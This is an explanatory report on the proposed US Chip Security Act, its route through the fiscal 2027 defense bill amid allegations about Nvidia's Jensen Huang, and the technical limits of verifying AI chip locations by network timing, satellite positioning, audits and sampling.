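Committee approval makes a bill available for a vote of the full House but does not schedule one. Huizenga again turned to the annual defense bill (the NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, and submitted the June 28 text as an amendment. A measure inside the NDAA does not need separate time on the Senate floor, and a president would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop it. But its sponsors lose control of the wording, because congressional leaders and committee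 chairs negotiate the final text in private.

### The administration's position

The Trump administration endorsed the idea of location checks before it took any public position on the bill. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that Commerce and other agencies explore using new or existing location verification features to make sure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. It also called for more monitoring of how foreign buyers use chips in places with a high risk of diversion.

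The plan asked agencies to explore location verification, while the Chip Security Act would set a deadline for a rule. Commerce already has broad power to attach conditions to exports, so the administration could have started without Congress. Supporters can cite the plan as evidence that the bill's aim fits the president's policy, and opponents can cite it as a reason to leave the matter to Commerce.

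The administration's decisions on sales, however, favored exports. It opposed the Gain AI Act, and in December 2025 Trump opened the Chinese market to the H200. Support for selling approved chips is consistent with support for checks on the rest, and Cotton originally made a similar argument. But the June 2026 text would let the Commerce Department's own report limit what the department had to require. An administration that wanted to protect chip sales could accept that version and then recommend light checks.

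*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill, so they evidently thought the White House could still be persuaded. Neither the White House nor Nvidia immediately responded when Reuters asked about the three chip bills on November 10, according to AsiaOne, which republished the story.

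### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Each chamber writes its own defense bill, and negotiators then agree on one text for both to pass. For fiscal 2027, the House bill was H.R. 8800 and the Senate bill was S. 4784. Negotiators can take a measure from either bill, or add one that neither chamber has voted on if the leaders and the responsible committees consent.

The House passed H.R. 8800 on July 22 (Speaker Mike Johnson, *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026), but that vote is poor evidence that the full House has approved the Chip Security Act. Huizenga's amendment does not show that the Act was in the bill when it passed, because submitting an amendment is only a request for a vote. In November, a Reuters story at AsiaOne put the three chip bills in "a Senate version" of the defense bill, and Mollenkamp's *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*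 (2026), in Roll Call, traced the chip provisions to a proposed manager's amendment to S. 4784.

On July 14, Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill over the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). That week, senators moved to add three export control measures aimed at China, including the Chip Security Act. The Chinese government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On July 23, Senate leaders withdrew the motion to take up S. 4784.

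Without that motion, the Senate could not debate the bill or vote on amendments to it. The senators in charge had proposed a manager's amendment containing the Chip Security Act, but the Senate had not adopted it. Reuters wrote in November that a Senate version "contains" the legislation, which fairly describes the package senators had assembled, but Mollenkamp's word, "proposed", describes its legal standing more exactly.

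Little had changed by the autumn. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, still compared the bill that the House had passed with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved.

On September 23, as Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Schumer held a news conference about the meeting with Senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Andy Kim of New Jersey, both Democrats. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes the news conference as part of a Democratic effort to press the president on his dealings with Xi. Warren also wanted Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table, according to Mills. Democrats were already treating Huang's access to the president as a security question six weeks before the reports about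 his private life.

### The allegations about Jensen Huang

In early November, journalists reported that Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, an executive at the cloud company Megaspeed, and that the US government believed she had spied for China. The chairmen of the House China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked him to come to a closed-door briefing. According to Mollenkamp, he admitted on November 8 to having had an affair.

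Trump said the next day that the FBI was looking into the allegations and that he supported Huang. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe the affair had compromised national security or the company's secrets, and that its own inquiry would examine all available information.

On November 10, Schumer called on Congress to pass the Chip Security Act and two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

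The bills address different ways for China to get computing power, and the first two depend on each other to some extent. Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial, so the AI Overwatch Act would mainly stop an administration from relaxing that policy. A ban alone would not stop a shell company from buying a server in Malaysia. It could make smuggling more profitable by removing any prospect of a legal supply, which would increase the need for the checks in the Chip Security Act.

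On the same day, Moolenaar, a Republican, also called for Congress to put restrictions on chip exports in the defense bill. He had cosponsored the Chip Security Act from the beginning. Two days later he added a new argument, telling reporters that Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and that the reports cast that advocacy in "a whole new light".

The argument gives officials some reason to investigate, because if a foreign intelligence service had influenced the head of Nvidia, they would have reason to recheck what he had told them about smuggling. But Nvidia's commercial interests are enough to explain its opposition to export controls. The case for checking chips is based on evidence that smugglers divert them, and Huang's acquaintance with Alice Huang does not change that evidence.

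### Resignation, return and a new accusation

Huang resigned on Thursday, November 12. That day the Senate's Republican majority leader, John Thune, told reporters he supported an investigation of Huang's possible influence on chip policy. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing. That night the three House chairmen sought a transcribed interview with Huang on December 1 and one with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 2. Moolenaar said the committees would subpoena Huang if he did not agree to a date.

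Lawmakers also sought testimony from the Commerce Department, which would run the chip checks. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to appear at a hearing. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the department's role and called Huang to a public hearing on December 3.

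Nvidia reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23. Lawmakers accused Trump of pressuring the company to take him back, according to *Schumer accuses Nvidia CEO of violating US export control law* (2026), a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne. Republicans were among the sharpest critics. Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina called the reinstatement a mistake, and Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said Congress might have to "put a babysitter" on Huang.

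Schumer went further on November 24, accusing Huang in a post on X of having shipped extremely advanced chips to China in violation of export control law. He compared this to selling rocket engines to the Soviet Union during the space race. Nvidia and the White House did not immediately comment. The same day, the top Democrats on four House committees wrote to Trump to ask what he had known about the relationship and to request records of his administration's communications with Nvidia's board.

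### What Huang told Congress

According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. He testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. The table lists the main allegations and responses as of that hearing.

| Allegation | Who makes it | Response |
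|---|---|---|
| Huang had an affair with Alice Huang | Press reports | Huang admits an affair, and acknowledged personal misconduct when senators asked about her |
| Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence | US officials, according to press reports | Huang says he did not believe she was an intelligence asset |
| Huang may have given her sensitive information | Lawmakers, as a question to investigate | Huang denies it |
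| Huang shipped advanced chips to China illegally | Schumer | Huang says Nvidia complied with export controls |
| Trump learned of the relationship a year earlier and did nothing | Schumer, citing press reports | Trump said on November 9 that the FBI was looking into the allegations and that he supported Huang |

Huang also testified that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing, a warning for people whom a foreign intelligence service may be targeting. If that is right, it also raises the question of why officials did not warn him. According to the reports that Schumer cited, they had thought the matter serious enough to brief the president.

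Asked about exports, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it *believed* was diverting them or would do so. This does not rule out that restricted chips reached China through Nvidia's customers. It is also compatible with his admission that smuggling happens, because a seller that loses track of its chips may have no definite belief about where they went.

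Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. Huang said staff there had seemed unwilling to let the inspectors look at some of the boxes, but he told Warren that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public about diversion, and he replied that his earlier statements were not lies. They disagreed largely about what Nvidia knew and when. The reports that Commerce could require under the Chip Security Act would not depend on what a company believed about its customer.

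Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, tried to keep the hearing on that subject. In her opening statement, which Hendrix transcribed, she said the main questions were about how Nvidia had profited at the expense of national security and why the government had let it, not about "who Mr. Huang slept with."

### The defense bill in early December

Scott signaled his support for the three chip bills on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, reported that this was the first time he had done so and called it a significant endorsement. According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put the measures in the defense bill, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. By either account, his support removed the main obstacle to passing the Chip Security Act through the defense bill.

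Negotiators had not released the final text when Faisal wrote on December 4, though they were expected to do so within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it. The agreement could also still fail. On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had warned that the MATCH Act might be left out of the defense bill because it was too broad and needed amending. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to argue against the act because the Dutch equipment maker ASML could lose much of its Chinese business.

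Gallego's warning was only about the MATCH Act. No foreign government is fighting the Chip Security Act as urgently, and negotiators could drop one bill and keep the others. Still, a package of three bills gives opponents more reasons to delay than a single bill would.

The Chip Security Act will lapse unless Congress enacts it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors would then have to introduce it again and take it back through committee. They would probably find colleagues willing to support it, but control of Congress changes hands in January, and the 42–0 vote would have no legal effect in the new House.

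Published descriptions suggest that the negotiators were using a version of the bill close to the House text of June 2026. According to Mollenkamp, the proposed Senate amendment would require mechanisms to verify whether chips had been diverted to countries of concern, as in the House text, whereas Cotton's original bill required a check of the chip's location. Faisal describes the December measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which also suggests a choice of methods. Warren was therefore describing something stricter than the likely text when she said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged".

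### What the scandal changed

The Chip Security Act was on the agenda before the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it with no opposing votes in March, and senators had assembled the three-bill package by mid-July, almost four months before Huang admitted the affair. The July failure resulted from the Iran dispute, not from concern about chips. The package would have come back in December even without the scandal, because negotiators usually settle the defense bill then.

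The better comparison is with the end of 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got the Gain AI Act removed at the same stage. In September 2026 the chip companies were trying much the same thing. By December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was answering questions under oath about smuggling, and a senator who wanted to weaken the chip provisions would have seemed to be helping a company under investigation. Trump's support for Huang may have made this worse for Nvidia by letting Democrats attack the president and the company together, while Republicans such as Cramer and Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania also called for tighter controls.

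Scott's endorsement is the clearest sign of a change. The package needed his consent as chairman, but he had not publicly supported it through the summer and autumn, and he endorsed it only on the morning of the Huang hearing. The timing suggests that the scandal influenced him, though he might have agreed anyway as the deadline approached. The scandal probably did more to protect the bills from removal than to win them new supporters in principle.

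Nvidia changed its conduct too, announcing on November 30 that its specialist AI cloud customers outside the United States would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its software for locating chips. At the hearing, Banks suggested that Huang now claimed to favor legislation that Nvidia had spent heavily to defeat. Huang said he did not recall the comment. Even if Nvidia comes to accept a legal requirement, it will have a strong interest in what Commerce's rule requires, and the June text leaves Commerce to decide most of that after the senators' attention has moved elsewhere.

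## Checking location by timed network signals

The network check that the Chip Security Act would accept works because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message within a few thousandths of a second, it must be fairly close to the computer that sent the message, regardless of the location its owner declared to customs.

The best-known design for checking the location of AI chips with timed network signals is in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They adapted it from research on cloud storage, where customers wanted to know whether a provider had moved their data to another country to save money.

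### The challenge and the reply

The check needs a secret key in the chip's hardware. The key is a long number with which the chip can produce a digital signature. A matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not create one. Advanced AI chips already contain keys of this kind, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The check then has four steps:

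1. A landmark server generates a random number that it has never used before. It sends the number to the chip and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops timing when the signature arrives.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key. If the signature is valid, the reply came from that chip, and the time it took limits how far away the chip can be.

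The server sends a new random number for each check so that the chip's owner cannot prepare the signature in advance. If the number were always the same, the owner could record one signature, ship the chip to China, and leave an ordinary computer behind to repeat the recording. The signature prevents another computer from answering in the chip's place. The timing uses only the server's clock, so a wrong clock on the chip does not affect the result.

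Most AI chips cannot run this exchange by themselves. The unsigned implementation outline *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which shares its title with the IAPS paper, explains that a central processing unit (CPU) in the same machine relays the messages. This is safe as long as the CPU cannot sign anything itself. If the CPU were in Malaysia and the AI chip in China, each new number would still have to travel to China and back before the reply could leave Malaysia, and the delay would make the chip less likely to pass the check. A smuggler who forwarded the messages through a virtual private network would also slow the reply by adding a detour.

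Network traffic can delay a reply even from a nearby chip, so the server repeats the exchange, typically 20 times in the outline's design, and keeps the shortest time. Traffic can only add to the travel time, so the fastest reply is the most accurate, and one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is near. The outline also recommends comparing results over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious.

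### From time to distance

The round-trip time has three parts: the number's journey to the chip, the time the chip takes to sign it, and the signature's journey back. Subtracting the signing time leaves the time spent traveling, and half of that is the most that one journey can have taken on average. This gives an upper limit on the distance:

**distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2**

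The server cannot measure the processing time directly. If it subtracts too much, the limit will be too short, and a distant chip could appear nearby. At the speed of light, each millisecond (a thousandth of a second) subtracted by mistake shortens the limit by 150 km. The safe choice is to subtract nothing, which makes the limit somewhat longer than necessary but never too short.

A strict limit on how far away a chip could be has to assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because no technology can exceed it. IAPS uses about 200 km per millisecond for its main calculations, which is the speed of light in the fiber-optic cable that carries most internet traffic. That figure is a true limit only if the signal spends the whole journey in fiber. Radio and laser links carry signals through air or space at nearly the vacuum speed, so someone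 with such a link might get a reply back sooner than the fiber formula allows, which would make the chip look closer than it was.

The strict limit makes every permitted distance one and a half times as long. An honest owner's chip is then more likely to fail the check, because the server cannot rule out that the chip is in a forbidden country. After moderate experimentation with real network times, IAPS estimated that this might happen in more than half of cases.

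In IAPS's own example from Japan, a chip in Tokyo responds to a landmark server in Osaka in about 9.3 milliseconds. If the signal travels at fiber speed, the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which excludes China. At vacuum speed, the limit is 1,400 km, just far enough to reach Shanghai. The strict check, which assumes vacuum speed, would therefore fail to clear a chip that had never left Tokyo. A landmark server in Tokyo would solve the problem, so the failure rate depends heavily on where the servers are.

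Another approach is to calibrate the formula by timing signals between the landmark servers, whose distances from one another are known. These timings show how far a signal usually travels in a given time. The outline proposes setting the maximum distance for each travel time so that about 95 percent of the observed distances fall below it. This produces much tighter estimates, but they are based on ordinary internet connections, and about one in 20 genuine measurements would exceed the supposed maximum.

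Supporters of the bill often claim that a chip cannot be made to appear closer to a server than it is. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a joint paper by an advocacy group and a company that sells location checks, calls this "physically impossible". That is true of the vacuum limit, as long as the chip's key is secret and the server is honest, but under a calibrated formula an unusually fast connection could make the chip appear closer than it is.

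### A server in Singapore and a chip in Johor

Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, and a landmark server is in Singapore. The server calculates distance using a processing time of zero and the speed of light in a vacuum.

If the reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 3 ÷ 2 = 450 km away. Hainan, the southernmost large island of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 4,500 km. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes Johor, but also Shenzhen and Shanghai, so the reply time doesn't show whether the chip is in China. The table gives the limits for other reply times.

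| Round-trip time | Limit at vacuum speed | Limit at fiber speed | Does the vacuum limit exclude mainland China and Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | Yes |
| 3 ms | 450 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 12 ms | 1,800 km | 1,200 km | Yes |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | No |
| 134 ms | 20,100 km, which covers the whole Earth | 13,400 km | No |

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one has many possible causes. Light could travel from Singapore to Johor and back in well under a millisecond, yet a congested network, an indirect cable route or a busy computer could stretch the round trip to 30 milliseconds. The owner could also delay the reply on purpose. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call the round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because whoever controls the machine can lengthen it but cannot reduce it below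 the true travel time.

The Singapore server can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but never that it is inside. For the check to be useful for enforcement, the owner must be responsible for producing a fast reply. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit, beyond which officials would treat a forbidden location as possible. A limit of 12 milliseconds would work in this example, because a data center in Johor with a normal connection should be able to meet it and a chip in Shenzhen could not. If a chip missed the limit day after day, BIS would have a reason to ask questions, but not proof that anyone had smuggled it.

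Even the 3-millisecond reply does not prove that the chip is in Johor, because Kuala Lumpur and part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra are also within 450 km of Singapore. If the owner sold the chip to a barred company in Kuala Lumpur, the Singapore server could get the same result.

### What more landmark servers add

Each reply limits the chip to a circle around the server that timed it, so with several servers the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose a second landmark server, in Kuala Lumpur, gets a reply in 1 millisecond. The chip is then within 150 km of Kuala Lumpur, while Johor's main data centers are nearly 300 km away. The Singapore server alone could not have detected the move, but the two servers together prove it. Timing can prove that a chip has left its licensed site only by showing that it is close to somewhere else.

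A server in Shanghai could in principle prove that a chip was there, but only if the smuggler let the chip respond to it. The Chinese authorities would also have physical access to the server, and IAPS warns that landmark servers within an adversary's reach would be easier to take over. It cites research by Jiang and colleagues in which controlling a third of the servers moved a device's estimated position by about 700 km.

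Adding servers helps only if some of them are near the chip. One server in the same city narrows down the chip's location more than dozens on other continents. If a server in Frankfurt receives a reply from a chip in Johor after 150 milliseconds, the circle of possible locations covers the Earth.

The number of servers needed depends on where the chips are going. IAPS estimated that a few servers each would be enough for the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because they are far from the restricted countries. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need about one for each major city or subregion, bringing the total to several dozen at most. Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a range of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. This agrees with Avellar and Grunewald's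 figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network. The top of that range is a quarter of the price of a $50 million server order.

Location is hardest to check near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out that a chip had been moved across the border. Equipment inside a data center can use up much of that time. The implementation outline therefore recommends placing servers more densely in such regions, and perhaps adding satellite positioning.

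The landmark servers can also check one another. Their positions are known, so each pair should get consistent times when they exchange messages. If someone secretly moved a server from Singapore to Hainan, it could no longer answer the other servers in the region as fast as before. ASF and GeoComply recommend regular checks. These checks make it harder to corrupt one server, but an attacker who controlled many could still report consistent false times.

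Some systems use all the replies to estimate the chip's most likely position. This is more informative than a set of limits but easier to manipulate, because a slow reply makes the chip appear farther away. IAPS describes a 2010 study in which Gill and colleagues moved estimated positions by up to 1,000 km by adding delays. The same delays would only have widened the circles in a system that used strict limits. For export controls, the main question is whether a chip can be in China, so the limits are the better basis for a decision. An estimated position is more useful for telling investigators where to look.

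### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

The obvious alternative is GPS, which can locate a phone to within a few meters, thousands of times more precisely than a network check. But with GPS, a device calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it, which causes two difficulties for AI chips.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that GPS signals are weak and often do not get through the walls of a data center. The chip would need a receiver and probably an antenna outside the building, but the bill does not call for hardware changes. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted and cheap to imitate. IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

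Newer satellite services can authenticate their signals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one from Galileo, the European satellite system, as offering better protection against imitation. It could help locate chips in a data center close to a border, where timing is too coarse to show which side they are on. But an authentic signal locates only the antenna that receives it, so BIS would also need some assurance that the chip was in the same place.

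Internet-address lookup is even cheaper. Every connection to the internet has a numerical address, and commercial databases match addresses to countries. Streaming services use this to decide what to show in France, for example. The databases rely on records of who holds each address and where the holder uses it, not on measurements of the machine's position. If a company routes its traffic through another country, the lookup will return that country. Address records are still a useful supplement to timing, since a mismatch between the two may be worth investigating.

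The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared these options in a 2026 study. Tavenner interviewed one of its researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed network replies met all four requirements, while satellite positioning and network-address methods fell short on security. Feldgoise added that timing had "serious limitations", so meeting the requirements does not mean the method works everywhere.

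### Measured accuracy

Published accuracy figures range from tens of kilometers to thousands. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a round trip over that distance takes about a fifth of a millisecond, and a round trip that short is possible only with a landmark server very close to the chip. IAPS gives a range of roughly 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and where the servers are.

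Some of these figures are errors, meaning the distance between a device's estimated position and its true one. Others are uncertainties, meaning how far a device could be from its claimed position without contradicting the measured times. Uncertainty matters more for export controls, because an estimate that is usually right is of little help if a chip 2,000 km from its claimed position could produce the same result.

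Sheng and colleagues measured uncertainty in *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a system designed to work even if some of the landmark servers are dishonest. With 450 servers, the uncertainty was below 100 km for about 45 percent of honest devices and below 1,000 km for about 95 percent. An uncertainty of 1,000 km would be good enough in Johor but useless in Hanoi or Seoul. The remaining 5 percent would also be a practical problem, because thousands of chips in a data center with a poor connection could fail the check together. The implementation outline describes this result as similar to that of Kohls and Diaz, who achieved a median error of under 100 km in Europe with 80 servers. The comparison is generous, because more than half of the devices in the *BFT-PoLoc* test had an uncertainty above 100 km.

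The most relevant recent measurements are from June 2026, when Alpay and Alpay tried to confirm the locations of GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they had rented over the internet. In their first attempt, they timed signals between a rented machine in Sofia, Bulgaria, and 48 fixed points, 30 of which answered. The smallest circle calculated from these times had a radius of 3,168 km. The test correctly excluded Singapore and New York but did not exclude Reykjavik, Iceland.

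Alpay and Alpay did much better with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. For a machine with an Nvidia B200 chip, 169 devices got a reply. The researchers discarded one device because its reply was too fast for its registered position, which suggested that the registration was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data center where it was supposed to be. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds. For a machine with an older V100 chip in an area with fewer measuring devices, the result was 270 km.

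| Test | Landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz, 2022 | 80 in Europe | Median error under 100 km |
| *BFT-PoLoc*, 2024 | 450 | Uncertainty under 100 km for about 45% of devices, under 1,000 km for about 95% |
| Alpay and Alpay, machine in Sofia | 30 | Smallest circle 3,168 km in radius |
| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
| Alpay and Alpay, V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site |

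Alpay and Alpay used the fiber speed, so strict limits would be wider. The B200's smallest circle would grow from a radius of 79 km to about 120 km, and the V100's from 298 km to about 450 km. Both would still be adequate for a data center in Johor. More importantly, the measuring devices timed a reply from the host machine's network connection, and the GPU did not sign it. The experiment therefore shows how accurate timing can be with nearby landmarks and a cooperative host, but does not test the whole procedure.

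Researchers have tried the signed version on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald describe that prototype as successful but rudimentary, and Transformer reports that it used rented Google servers as landmarks. Neither source gives an accuracy figure. Nvidia's own software also times replies to the company's servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes its accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based services.

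### Chips that are offline

The method works only when a chip has power and a network connection. A chip in transit from the factory to the data center has neither, so a smuggler who redirects a shipment bound for Malaysia will not trigger a failed check at the time. If the chips later run in China without a connection to the landmark servers, they still will not send a reply that could reveal their location.

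BIS can notice that chips are not responding only if someone knows which chips should be. IAPS and Avellar and Grunewald both recommend a central register of chips and their expected locations, which the bill would leave optional. With a register, an official could see, for example, that 500 chips sold to a firm in Johor in March had still not responded in June.

A chip may also fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as being kept as a spare, waiting for a building to get power, or sitting in a machine under repair. Many data centers also routinely block unexpected outside messages for security, so owners would have to configure their networks to allow the checks. The outline suggests that the chip should open the connection and that owners should report events such as reselling or retiring a chip. These steps would make unexplained failures to respond rarer, but the reports would bring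 back some reliance on the owner's word.

How often a chip is checked also matters. A chip that is checked once a month could leave Johor the day after a successful check and be in use in China for weeks before anyone noticed. Each check takes a fraction of a second, so more frequent checks would shorten that period with little extra burden.

### Congested and indirect networks

Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. Network companies send it along routes that depend on their contracts, their cables and the amount of other traffic. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to a website hosted in New York, which might travel 11,050 km although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. Repeating a measurement can avoid delays caused by brief congestion, but not those caused by the length of the cables.

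In an extreme case reported by IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, Slovakia, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. At the speed of light in a vacuum, 356 milliseconds gives an upper limit of more than 53,000 km on the distance between the two cities, although no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

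Officials would need to know what response time was normal for each data center before they could tell which slow replies were suspicious. AI Frontiers makes the common argument that a deliberately delayed reply would alert the authorities because it would produce a suspiciously large area of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. That may well be true in Singapore, where fast connections are normal, but on a route like the one from Seoul to Shanghai, a machine whose replies were not deliberately delayed could produce an area just as large. The best way to find out what is normal for a data center is to measure from a nearby server soon after installation.

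### Reliance on the key

This assumes that the secret key exists only inside the chip. If someone extracted a copy, another computer close to the landmark server could sign the random numbers and send fast, valid replies while the chip was in China. The calculated distance limit would then be correct for that computer but not for the chip.

How likely this is depends on the attacker. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and that removing it would need highly specialized tools. ASF and GeoComply go further and call the key "unextractable". *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) considers that too strong, because Nvidia did not design the protection to withstand advanced attackers with physical access to the chip. Smugglers always have physical access, but the cost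 and skill involved would probably deter a small reseller. A state-backed buyer with thousands of chips would have more reason to try.

Tee and Happel instead propose identifying each chip by small physical differences from manufacturing, which affect the order in which its parts finish a task. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record how it performed a series of test calculations. A landmark server could later have the chip repeat one of those calculations and compare the result with the record. In a trial with 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. The method would have to work for hundreds of thousands of chips, after years of use and at different temperatures, before BIS could depend on it.

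Speed is the greater difficulty. Each run of the test took about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to allow for when it calculates the distance. If a chip's owner could run the calculation just 1 percent faster, the reply would come back 29 milliseconds early, enough to hide more than 4,300 km of distance. Running the test separately from the timed reply does not help, because it would then show which chip did the calculation but not where. Alpay and Alpay's similar fingerprint has this weakness, since they measured it separately from the network times. Until such a test takes a short and very steady amount of time, the location check will depend on the secrecy of the key.

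## Audits and company attestations

Two of the methods the Chip Security Act would accept need no signal from the chip. In an on-site audit, someone counts the chips, and in a company attestation, a firm vouches for them. Both methods work for offline chips and require no secret key, but they rely on people, who can make mistakes or lie.

### Counting chips on site

The June 2026 text does not specify who would carry out the audits, how often, or how many chips they would have to examine. Commerce could send its own officers, require the seller to send staff (as Nvidia did at Megaspeed's data centers), or have the chips' owner hire an outside auditor. A seller that hopes for more orders and an auditor paid by the owner both have a reason not to inspect thoroughly.

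The nearest existing model is what BIS calls a post-shipment verification, a visit to a foreign buyer after delivery. In a 2026 audit of BIS's work against illegal exports to Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General describes the steps:

1. A specialist searches export records, license records and intelligence reports for a risky shipment.
2. The specialist asks the exporter for the license, invoice and shipping papers, and notifies the foreign government or the buyer of the visit.
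3. An officer goes to the site, checks that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as declared, and collects evidence.
4. The specialist recommends a rating and a supervisor decides. "Favorable" means full compliance, "unfavorable" means signs of a violation, and "unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check, for example because the buyer refused entry.
5. After an unfavorable or unverified result, the specialist puts the buyer on a watch list, so that its future license applications get extra scrutiny. An unfavorable result should also start a preliminary investigation.

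For AI chips, the exporter's records would need to list the serial number of every server and preferably of every chip inside. The inspector would compare those numbers with the ones on the machines. If a listed number is absent, a chip may be missing, and if there is an unlisted number, someone may have swapped a machine. Labels on the outside of a server are quick to read but don't show whether the chips are still inside, so to check that, the inspector has to open the server or rely on software that the owner controls.

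The Super Micro case shows how a smuggler might defeat such a check. Prosecutors allege that three people linked to the company diverted servers through a Southeast Asian buyer and put thousands of non-working replicas in their place. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology To China*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, replicas stood in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say that before a later Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas. The defendants are presumed innocent.

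Matching serial numbers does little to protect against copied labels. An inspector could run a better test by choosing some machines and having the owner switch them on. As in the network check, each chip would then have to sign a random number with its secret key, which a replica could not do. The inspector could also ask why servers worth millions of dollars were sitting in boxes, and whether the buyer had a building with enough power to run them.

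### How many chips to check

An inspector does not have to examine every chip to discover that some are gone. Suppose a site should have 10,000 chips and 100 are missing. If the inspector picks one listed chip at random, the chance that it is there is 99 percent. With each further pick, it becomes less likely that every chip so far has been present. For a sample of *n* different chips, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

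**1 − (9,900/10,000 × 9,899/9,999 × …), with *n* fractions in the product**

| Chips checked | Chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

Checking 3 percent of the chips therefore detects the problem 95 percent of the time. Smaller thefts are much harder to detect. If only 10 chips were missing, the same sample of 300 would reveal the theft about 26 percent of the time.

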